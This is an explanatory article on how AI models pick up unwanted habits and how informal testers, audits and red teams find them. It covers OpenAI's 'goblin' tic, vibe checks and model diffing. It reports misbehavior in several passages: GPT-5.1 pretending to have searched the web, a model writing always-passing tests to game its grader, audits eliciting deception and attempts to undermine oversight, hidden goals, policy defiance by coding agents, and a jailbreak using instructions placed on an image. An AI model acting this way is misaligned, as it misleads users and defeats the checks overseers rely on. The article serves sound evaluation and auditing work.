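Some users had noticed the habit by the spring of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI first saw it clearly that November, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking the model's answers for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include both words in the check. "Goblin" was 175% more common than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

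OpenAI's lack of alarm was reasonable given the numbers. A 175% rise makes a word 2.75 times as common. If "goblin" had previously appeared in one answer in 10,000, someone who got ten answers a day would now see it about once a year.

The habit was harder to overlook in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. A Hacker News post, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, reported three uses of "goblin" in four messages, including "hiding exclusions like little goblins". The post estimated that goblins or gremlins turned up in more than half of the user's conversations.

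### Tracing the cause

OpenAI investigated again, and this time it found that the goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a particular *personality*, a setting that changes ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt that described a playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how much more often Nerdy used the word:

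(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as a response from the rest of ChatGPT.

The contrast between Nerdy and other responses had probably been much weaker a few months earlier. According to an OpenAI chart, goblin mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under "Quirky", 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default personality, and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". If the 78-fold difference describes GPT-5.4, and mentions outside Nerdy rose by about as much as they did under the default, Nerdy responses from GPT-5.2 would have contained only about three times as many goblins as other responses, which would have been much harder to notice.

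The Nerdy prompt accounted for some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

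OpenAI did not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the signal favoring creatures in 16. If the signal were equally likely to favor creatures or not in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favor them in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The percentage does not show how strongly the signal favored creatures, but even a weak bias can matter when training applies it repeatedly. If each round of training made goblins 5% more common, 75 rounds would make them about 39 times as common.

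The cause was much harder to find from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post about a quick test of several models, reported that the Codex system prompt strongly changed how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 treated goblins but made no difference to earlier models. The writer took this as evidence against training with human feedback as the cause, and leaned toward the idea that coding personas prompted the goblin metaphors. OpenAI's explanation, published soon afterward, relied on reward scores and a breakdown of real traffic, which outsiders could not see.

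### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which did not explain why goblins also appeared in other responses. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose in both cases together, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred to responses without the prompt.

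If the rate of goblin mentions doubles from 2% to 4% under Nerdy and from 0.02% to 0.04% elsewhere, the proportional increase is the same, but the rate is still 100 times as high under Nerdy. The chart of released models is harder to reconcile with the finding of equal proportional increases, because mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.64 times as common under the default. OpenAI did not explain the difference, or report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether goblin mentions outside Nerdy disappeared.

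Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments inspired by the case. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of four behaviors, one of which was mentioning goblins. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 trained models. They then measured how closely each behavior stayed tied to its prompt:

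narrowness = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts

When Llama was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 60.1% of responses with that prompt and 50.5% with others, so the habit was nearly as common under other prompts. Behaviors generally spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default. The researchers measured the default state before this training by averaging the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how much the behavior stayed limited to that prompt was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

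Goblin metaphors learned under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which describes a persona somewhat different from the default assistant, mostly remained limited to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points. By itself, this suggests that the goblin metaphors learned under Nerdy should have spread less than they did.

Earlier training can largely remove that separation. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it the same habit under other prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. The goblin training also affected a different habit learned later. When the researchers trained the model to praise users' solutions, its tendency to confirm wrong answers spread more widely, and the gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

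OpenAI describes a similar sequence in its own training. The Nerdy reward favored playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model began mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as fine-tuning examples, which made the model still more likely to mention goblins, including in responses that might become examples for the next round. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

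The experiments used much smaller models, which learned about goblins from examples instead of rewards. The results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but cannot show how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from recycled responses.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, soon after launching GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions fell sharply. It also removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality.

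After employees noticed the goblin habit in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against it to the tool's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction became public with Codex's source code. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the full text, which bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

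An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that let people run Codex without the instruction if they wanted the goblin metaphors back.

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep the habit from spreading during training by mixing the goblin examples with ordinary responses that the original model had written with no system prompt. Llama still mentioned goblins in 64.7% of responses with the training prompt, but in only 5.4% with other prompts, down from 50.5%. Developers can use this method without knowing which habit might spread, because it preserves the model's default behavior as a whole. It is less suitable for an update meant to change the default behavior, because developers would have to decide which changes to keep.

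### Habits without a name

There is no complete list of habits to test a model for. Before releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI could have tested it for goblin metaphors, but it could equally have tested for nautical metaphors, jokes about printers or frequent use of the word "honestly". A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, and many habits, such as being overfamiliar, do not depend on particular words.

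The goblin metaphors were also hard to catch because each one was harmless. A grader that reads one response at a time could reasonably approve, or even enjoy, each "little goblin", because the problem was how often the model repeated the metaphor. A reward signal that scores responses one at a time has the same limitation. People who use a model every day see many of its responses and can get tired of the repetition.

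After the safety researcher's request, OpenAI knew which words to count. It could then measure how often they appeared across all its traffic, compare personalities and search its training data. Software that compares two models can sometimes help identify what to count, but OpenAI learned of these words from a person who had come across them.

Counting words still required judgment, because a rise in "frog" might only mean that more people were asking about frogs. When OpenAI looked for related habits, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

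### More serious habits

An unwanted goblin in a business email is a minor nuisance, and some users liked the goblins, but the same sort of accident can teach a model to deceive people. GPT-5.1, the model in which OpenAI first noticed the goblins, also had a habit that OpenAI called "calculator hacking". It used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI blamed a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, according to a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader. The habit made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release.

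Zhao and colleagues found that a habit of this kind can spread beyond the prompt used in training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution that passed a test the model had written. The model learned to write tests that always passed. It paired such a test with a wrong solution in 49.8% of responses with the training prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that explicitly forbade this. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's default behavior, the rate fell to 0.2% or less with every prompt they tried, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy.

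OpenAI wrote that the goblin investigation had produced new tools for auditing models' behavior, but did not describe them. Its closest later account of such a tool is about simulating deployment by replaying recent conversations with a new model, and does not mention goblins. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behavior.

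Predictions of how often a known habit will occur can also be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which employees used on a limited basis before any wider release. It failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and then restored limited use.

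Even auditors searching for unexpected behavior have to decide what counts as a problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also audited real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehavior. They were looking for misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tools, so overuse of goblin metaphors would not have counted.

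## What informal testers do that test sets do not

People who use a model can object to anything, including things they had never thought about, while auditors look for particular kinds of misbehavior. Informal testing also differs from a test set in how testers choose prompts, what they compare the answers with, and how long they keep going.

### How a hands-on session works

An informal tester reads each answer before choosing the next prompt, which is impossible with a fixed test set.

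Suppose Ana is trying a new version of a chatbot on a letter she needs to write, asking her landlord to fix a heater by March 1. The draft is good. She asks for a shorter one, and the model leaves out the deadline. To check whether it can still recall the deadline, she asks what it was, and the model answers correctly. She pastes in some meeting notes that the old version shortened for her last month, and this time the model leaves out the budget figure. She also notices that every reply ends with an offer to do something else, which she doesn't remember from the old version and finds tiresome.

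In four prompts, Ana has found a likely fault and ruled out one explanation for it. A test set might also include a request to shorten a letter, but a grader that checked only length and grammar would pass the answer. Her evidence is still weak, because she has seen only two omissions and may be wrong about the old version.

A tester who follows a suspicion also has less time to check everything else, so she is more likely than a fixed test set to miss a fault entirely, but much more likely to understand it if she finds it. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time on one topic out of 50 and never on the others, and there is time for 200 prompts. A fixed set with four prompts per topic has a 76% chance of producing at least one failure, but on average only 1.2 of the 200 answers will be failures, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A tester who tries two prompts per topic has only a 51% chance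 of seeing the fault. If she does see it, she can use the remaining 100 prompts on that topic and get about 30 more examples.

People who use a model for their own work can reach the opposite conclusion from a benchmark of the same skill. Parrott (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes how the staff of Every, a company that publishes articles and makes software, used GPT-5.6 Sol for about a month before its release. Sol came last of six models on Every's writing benchmark, yet the staff overwhelmingly preferred it to Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 for daily writing. The benchmark tested what a model wrote without guidance, so it did not measure how well a model takes correction. In their own work, the writers gave Sol style guides and examples, and corrected it as they went. Parrott went through 24 drafts of the review in six to eight hours, so a model that revised quickly and followed directions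 was more useful to her than one with a better first draft. The staff knew which model they were using, which may also have influenced their preference.

### What people test and how they judge it

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied informal testing itself. They first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, which the survey defined broadly as judging it with one's own prompts or tasks, and 86% said a model had at some point felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested.

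The most common method was trying tasks from one's own work (73.5%), followed by comparing answers from different models (65.3%). People also checked the model's tone (49.0%), gave it deliberately vague instructions (44.9%), or repeated a prompt to see whether the answer changed (38.8%). Only 10.2% had a consistent set of prompts for new models, while 51.1% improvised. Improvising makes it easier to find something unexpected but harder to tell whether a new version is worse than the last.

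Respondents most often said that benchmarks fail to measure how well a model fits into their work (61.4%) and its style, tone or personality (40.9%). But when they judged answers themselves, 91.8% named correctness among the things that mattered most, compared with 59.2% who named clarity.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each comparison had to name a model, describe at least one specific test and include a subjective judgment. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract and label the individual tests, and then checked the results.

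From the survey and these comparisons, Itzhak and colleagues drew up two lists. Seven *input dimensions* describe what a person chooses to test:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- its real-world context
- the role or audience the user specifies
- how much the prompt leaves unsaid
- how strict its constraints are
- whether it includes reference material

Eleven *output dimensions* describe how the person judges the answers. Some, such as correctness and reliability, are familiar from benchmarks. Others are harder to score, such as cognitive load (how tiring an answer is to follow) and friction (how much the model resists what the user is trying to do). Ana's missing deadline would be a correctness problem, and the constant offers of help would be a style or friction problem.

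To test whether these choices matter, the researchers built an automated version of a vibe check. It starts from a short description of a user, such as an undergraduate with limited experience programming in Python. A language model rewrites standard coding problems as that user might ask them. Other models then pick which of two answers suits the user better, but if only one answer passes the problem's original tests, that answer wins.

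The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o on 100 problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. The reworded prompts, which contain no information about the user, are a control.

| Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Reworded | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| Personalized | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

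The top row shows the effect of the criteria, because the prompts are the same for all four users. GPT-5.1 wins 9% of comparisons by a beginner's standards and 88% by an advanced developer's. A pass-or-fail score would hardly distinguish the two models. When Itzhak and colleagues counted a problem as a tie if both models solved it, 93% of the comparisons on the original prompts were ties.

GPT-5.1 often gives short answers that go straight to the solution, which a beginner may not want. When the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 went from losing most comparisons to winning 94% of them. The effect was much weaker for two Qwen models, where the larger won 54% of the beginner's comparisons with both the original and the personalized prompts.

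The evidence is better for the first effect than for the second. Six graduate students judged 32 of the comparisons from the point of view of a beginner or an advanced developer. On the original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the model judges 89% of the time. On the personalized prompts, those figures fell to 40% and 50%, so no person has confirmed the most striking reversals. The disagreement doesn't show that the model judges were wrong, because only eight comparisons used personalized prompts, and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them.

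GPT-5.1 also wrote the personalized prompts and served as one of the judges. Excluding judges that were also competitors barely changed the comparison with GPT-4o, but it cut GPT-5.1's share of wins against a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 58% to 40% for the advanced developer. The experiment covered only single answers to coding problems, not the follow-up questions that are central to a real session. Nearly all the survey respondents had a technical background, so their habits may not be typical of chatbot users.

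### Finding differences automatically

Itzhak and colleagues worked out their criteria before comparing the models. An earlier system by Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, finds the criteria in the answers themselves. GPT-4o reads small batches of answers from two models to the same prompts and proposes ways in which they differ, such as "formal" versus "friendly". Two cheaper models then judge each pair of answers. The score is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are similar or the judges' verdicts depend on the order in which they see them. The average is the *separability score*:

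separability = (pairs where A is higher − pairs where B is higher) / all pairs

If A is friendlier in 50 of 100 pairs and B in 20, the separability is 0.30. VibeCheck drops a difference if its separability is below 0.05 or if the judges rarely agree on it. It then searches the pairs it still can't tell apart for more differences.

Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to Llama 3 70B, which was as popular with users of a comparison site as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, and commented less on ethics. Using such differences, it correctly identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a generic list of qualities. It predicted which answer users preferred only 61% of the time, about as well as the generic list.

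VibeCheck can also find differences between models that accuracy scores do not show. On mathematics problems that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had both solved, it identified which model wrote an answer 97% of the time. Llama tended to explain too much, and model judges preferred GPT-4o's answers in 76% of cases.

More recent methods look for the effects of changing a model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and found changes that Google had not documented. The preview included tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% in the stable version, and formatted equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. A benchmark that scored only the content of the answers would have missed both changes.

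Kempf and colleagues measure separately how often a difference appears (its frequency) and how often it then points to the right model (its accuracy). This matters for rare faults. They tested one model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. Harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons but identified the model correctly every time. In VibeCheck's terms, separability is

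frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1) = 0.034 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.034

which is below the 0.05 cutoff, so VibeCheck would have thrown away the most important difference between the models. A verbal habit that appears in one answer in a hundred would disappear in the same way.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter check against false alarms. One language model reads 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models that wrote them differ. A second gets that description and a new answer, without being told which model wrote it, and scores which model the answer fits better. The researchers keep a description only if these scores distinguish the two models significantly better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions they test.

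Researchers edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B. A fixed test of the model's personality, based on yes-or-no answers, showed almost no change. But when the edited model wrote at length, it often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model had also become more willing to justify harm or deception.

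The choice of prompts still limits what such a method can find. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues examined a model that had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the check. On prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, showing that the model now left more blanks and made more factual errors. The method also relies on typical answers to single prompts, so it can miss rare failures and those that develop over a conversation.

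### Auditing agents

An *auditing agent* is a language model that questions another model and, like a human tester, chooses each prompt after reading the last answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports tests of such agents on models with implanted faults. One agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviors. Another identified a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%.

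The first agent also found unplanned behavior in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. A test set of single questions could not have shown this, and probably nobody would have written a longer test for it. But the agent also produced many conversations that were only potentially worrying, and a person had to read them to decide whether they showed a real problem.

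Anthropic later released Petri, a general tool of this kind. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that the tool tested 14 leading models from 111 starting instructions and drew out behaviors such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The starting instructions still determine which situations the agent explores, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new ones and measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. An add-on to the third version can run tests with a model's real system prompt and harness, which brings the audit closer to what customers use.

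Auditing agents can also describe how models differ in misbehavior that is hard to define in advance. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) examined surprising or reckless actions that coding models take while trying to do what the user wants. In 900 audits, each of three leading models had its own pattern of such actions, and only Kimi K3 showed a distinct tendency to defy policies.

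### What people still catch first

People are better at noticing faults when the testing model lacks the knowledge needed to detect them. Dunlap and colleagues studied VibeCheck, which uses a GPT model to propose differences between sets of answers. They compared its findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT took questions literally where humans inferred what the person wanted to know, and that it sometimes invented facts. Dunlap and colleagues attributed these misses to the GPT model, since it probably had both weaknesses itself.

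Every's head of operations, Arielle Shipper, had been impressed by Sol, but late in testing she caught a serious calculation error while using it to analyze data on how people used ChatGPT. Her case also shows a limit of informal testing, because she found the error only after using the model a good deal.

Other faults don't appear in the answers that an automated method compares. Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, and neither of their two methods detected this. The model never expressed the assumption in its answers to their prompts, few of which gave it any reason to. A man who asked that model for advice about clothes might notice immediately.

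People can also report a problem before they can say what it is. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with hidden behaviors, which Anthropic and its collaborators built to test auditing agents. Its instructions for one agent give "The model behaves strangely" as an example of a bad answer. A benchmark needs answers precise enough to mark right or wrong. But OpenAI's testers said roughly the same thing about GPT-4o in April 2025, and it was one of the few warnings the company had. This case doesn't show how often such impressions are right, but a system that rejects vague answers can't pass on warnings like this one.

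### How red-teaming differs

Red-teamers, like informal testers, choose their prompts as they go, and companies often run both kinds of testing before the same launch. The two groups differ mainly in what they look for.

| | Vibe check | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To judge what a model is like to use | To find ways it can cause harm or break its rules |
| Who does it | Model designers, employees, users | Security and subject experts, crowdworkers, other language models |
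| What counts as a finding | Anything the tester dislikes, even if it is hard to describe | A harmful or forbidden result, ideally with steps to reproduce it |
| Usual result | An overall impression with examples | A list of failures |

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. For each finding, the team records the system, the person the testers were imitating, the steps, the weakness and the resulting harm. In one case, a model that accepts text and images usually refused a written request for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers placed the same kind of instructions on top of an image. An engineer can reproduce that failure and check whether a fix works, which is much harder with a complaint that a model feels cold.

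One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking". Benchmarks measure harms that people already understand, while a red team can look for new ones. For example, Microsoft's team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. The weakness came from combining the two, so testing only the model's written answers might not have revealed how serious it was.

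Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident. This overlaps with vibe checks, but the team is still looking for harm. Someone red-teaming the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as an ordinary user might well have reported that it praised a person for stopping their medication, but would have had less reason to report that it called a dull remark profound.

Red-teaming has a longer history and a more established name, but its methods vary. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six public cases and found no agreement on the purpose, the risks to look for or what to report. Testers published examples of the harmful behavior they found in only three of the six cases. Testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to one kind of risk because it was easy to get harmful answers there, and left harder problems unexplored.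 Feffer and colleagues argued that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater". Companies do not disclose all their testing, so their private methods may be better than those in the public cases.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Vibe checks partly remedy this because testers judge the whole experience of using a product, but the checks are even less standardized than red teaming.

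### Why neither gives a rate

Neither a vibe check nor a red-teaming exercise shows how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. The overall failure rate depends on how common each kind of prompt is:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts about one sensitive subject and never on anything else. If that subject makes up 0.1% of real traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.04%. A tester who spends half of a session on the subject will see failures in about 20% of answers, 500 times the rate in real traffic. Another tester who never brings it up will see none. Both have tested the model properly, but the failure rates they see depend as much on their choice of prompts as on the model.

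Adding more testers would not show how often a problem affects ordinary users, because the testers may all be drawn to the same prompts. In one of the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, Anthropic published 38,961 attacks on its models. A collection that large is useful for testing other models, but the share of attacks that succeeded does not measure how often ordinary users are harmed.

Informal testers' findings would be easier to use if testers kept better records. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for red teams, including which version they tested, what risks they looked for, how much time they had and who will fix the problems. The dimensions that Itzhak and colleagues identified could serve a similar purpose for vibe checks. A tester could note the task, the prompt, the version used for comparison and the quality that seemed worse, and still be free to try anything.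 If everyone had to use the same prompts, the results would be easier to compare, but the vibe check would become another test set.

Somebody has to turn an informal tester's finding into a test and run it on a representative sample of prompts to measure how often the behavior occurs. Microsoft's red team helps define new kinds of harm and build ways to measure them. Anthropic has an agent that builds a test from a description of a behavior. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish models with the behavior from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few behaviors that were subtle or rare.

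## When users' complaints are right and when they are wrong

Companies rarely publish a postmortem when they find no fault behind a complaint. The confirmed faults in GPT-4o, Claude and Claude Code therefore make informal testers look more reliable than they are, and nobody knows how many similar waves of complaints were unfounded. A few episodes with less clear outcomes help correct this bias, although they also drew more attention than most complaints do.

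### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had declined since its release that March. Some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to prove the users right. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. On one task, working out step by step whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

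Those figures come from a revised version of the study. The first version used 500 prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. They concluded that both models were guessing and GPT-4 had not lost any ability.

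Chen and his co-authors then added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still did much better. The two results probably differ because the studies tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the easy ones, those with a factor below 30. The revised study sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. A model can score well on that set by rejecting the obvious composites and calling everything else prime.

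The clearest change was that the June version of GPT-4 no longer followed the instruction to work step by step. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. The instruction had raised accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability* (what it can do with the right prompt) from its *behavior* (what it does with a particular prompt). They found no evidence that GPT-4's capability had declined, but acknowledged that this is little comfort to someone whose usual prompts have stopped working. Such a user could correctly notice that GPT-4 had become worse for their work but mistakenly conclude that OpenAI had made it less intelligent. Other users would have noticed an improvement, since the June version was better at questions that required combining several facts.

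### The "lazy" GPT-4

Later that year, users made a more specific complaint that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and left code unfinished. OpenAI (2023) replied on December 8 that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that any laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In a further post, reprinted by Search Engine Roundtable, the company said that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

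If OpenAI's account is right, anyone who thought the model had got worse between mid-November and early December was mistaken about the timing. The laziness could still have been real, because the November model might have been lazy from the start. CIO Dive quotes OpenAI as saying that training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and writing styles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, the company tested new models thoroughly with offline evaluations and A/B tests, so a lazy model had apparently passed both.

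*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, published by the coding tool Aider, tests the complaint about laziness with 89 programming tasks designed to provoke it. GPT-4 Turbo, the November model, scored only 20%, and on 12 tasks it left a comment such as "add logic here" in place of code. The model was about a third as lazy when asked to write its edits as a unified diff, a standard list of added and removed lines. Two programmers using the same model through tools that asked for different formats could therefore have honestly disagreed about how lazy it was.

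Users who complained that GPT-4 Turbo was lazy had noticed a real habit, but its cause was unclear and so was the success of the fix. In January 2024, OpenAI released an updated model intended to reduce the laziness. Its announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), does not say what had caused the problem. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new model seemed lazier overall, although it did worse than its predecessor only with unified diffs and did better with Aider's older format. In early February, Sam Altman wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024).

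### Codex in autumn 2025

Complaints about Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. The team had seen no decline in its own use or in its main product metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to look for one. They reported their findings on October 31. As Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, explains on the team's behalf, they found no single large fault that would account for a steady decline, but they did find several small problems:

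- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it.
- More sessions were using compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of these summaries in a session rose.
- When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which was risky if something interrupted it halfway.
- A bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

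The engineers also found no regression from two months of prompt changes or from turning on web search. They found two stray line breaks in the requests that Codex sent to the model, but concluded that these were harmless. Response times had improved overall, although users had complained that tasks took longer. In some of the sessions users reported, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so those users may well have been right that their own tasks took longer.

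Reports of specific symptoms, such as Codex suddenly switching to Korean, led engineers to specific faults. OpenAI found little support for the broader claim that Codex was steadily getting worse. But it was investigating its own product, and it relied partly on evaluations, which could have missed a decline limited to unusual work.

### Complaints in 2026

In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Codex user describes an afternoon in February when the model suddenly became slower and felt very different. The user checked the program's logs, which listed the older GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Such an entry is strong evidence that something changed, but it does not show why or whether the answers were worse.

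Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, admitted in May that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for two days. Sottiaux announced a complete fix the next day.

The July complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to assess. An experiment reportedly cut a reasoning setting from 960 to 128. If so, the affected users had good reason to suspect that the model was reasoning less, but those numbers alone do not show how much worse its answers became.

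In September, users complained that GPT-6 Astra had become much less capable within days of its release. The cause is unknown. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, describes claims that Chinese-speaking users suffered most and that OpenAI was sending many of them to weaker models. It suggests that OpenAI was short of computing power, but gives no evidence and doesn't quote the company. OpenAI released a new version of its app on September 15, and some users said it partly helped. Their reports are weak evidence, because people who expect a fix may see an improvement whether or not there is one.

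Astra users also shared a web page that tries to identify a model from the "random" numbers it picks, since each model's picks follow a characteristic pattern. This is more objective than judging whether an answer seems stupid. But the article gives no error rate for the test, and even a correct identification could not rule out that the model was running with lower reasoning effort.

### Why impressions mislead

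A model can seem to decline when nothing has changed. Willison (2023) thought this was the most likely explanation for that summer's complaints about GPT-4, since people notice more of a model's flaws once the novelty wears off. Chance can add to the effect. People whose first few attempts go unusually well are more likely to adopt a new model, and their later results will tend to be closer to the model's average.

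People also give a model harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If a fifth of someone's tasks are hard, they will see it succeed 84% of the time. If half their tasks are hard a month later, the success rate falls to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened with Codex, because its users were connecting it to more outside tools over time, while OpenAI's tests favored simpler setups.

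With enough users, some will have a bad week by chance. Suppose a million people each give a model 20 tasks in a week and it fails at 20% of them. The typical user sees four failures, but about 1% of users, or 10,000 people, see nine or more. If one in a hundred of those people posts about it, a forum gets 100 sincere reports of a decline even though the model hasn't changed.

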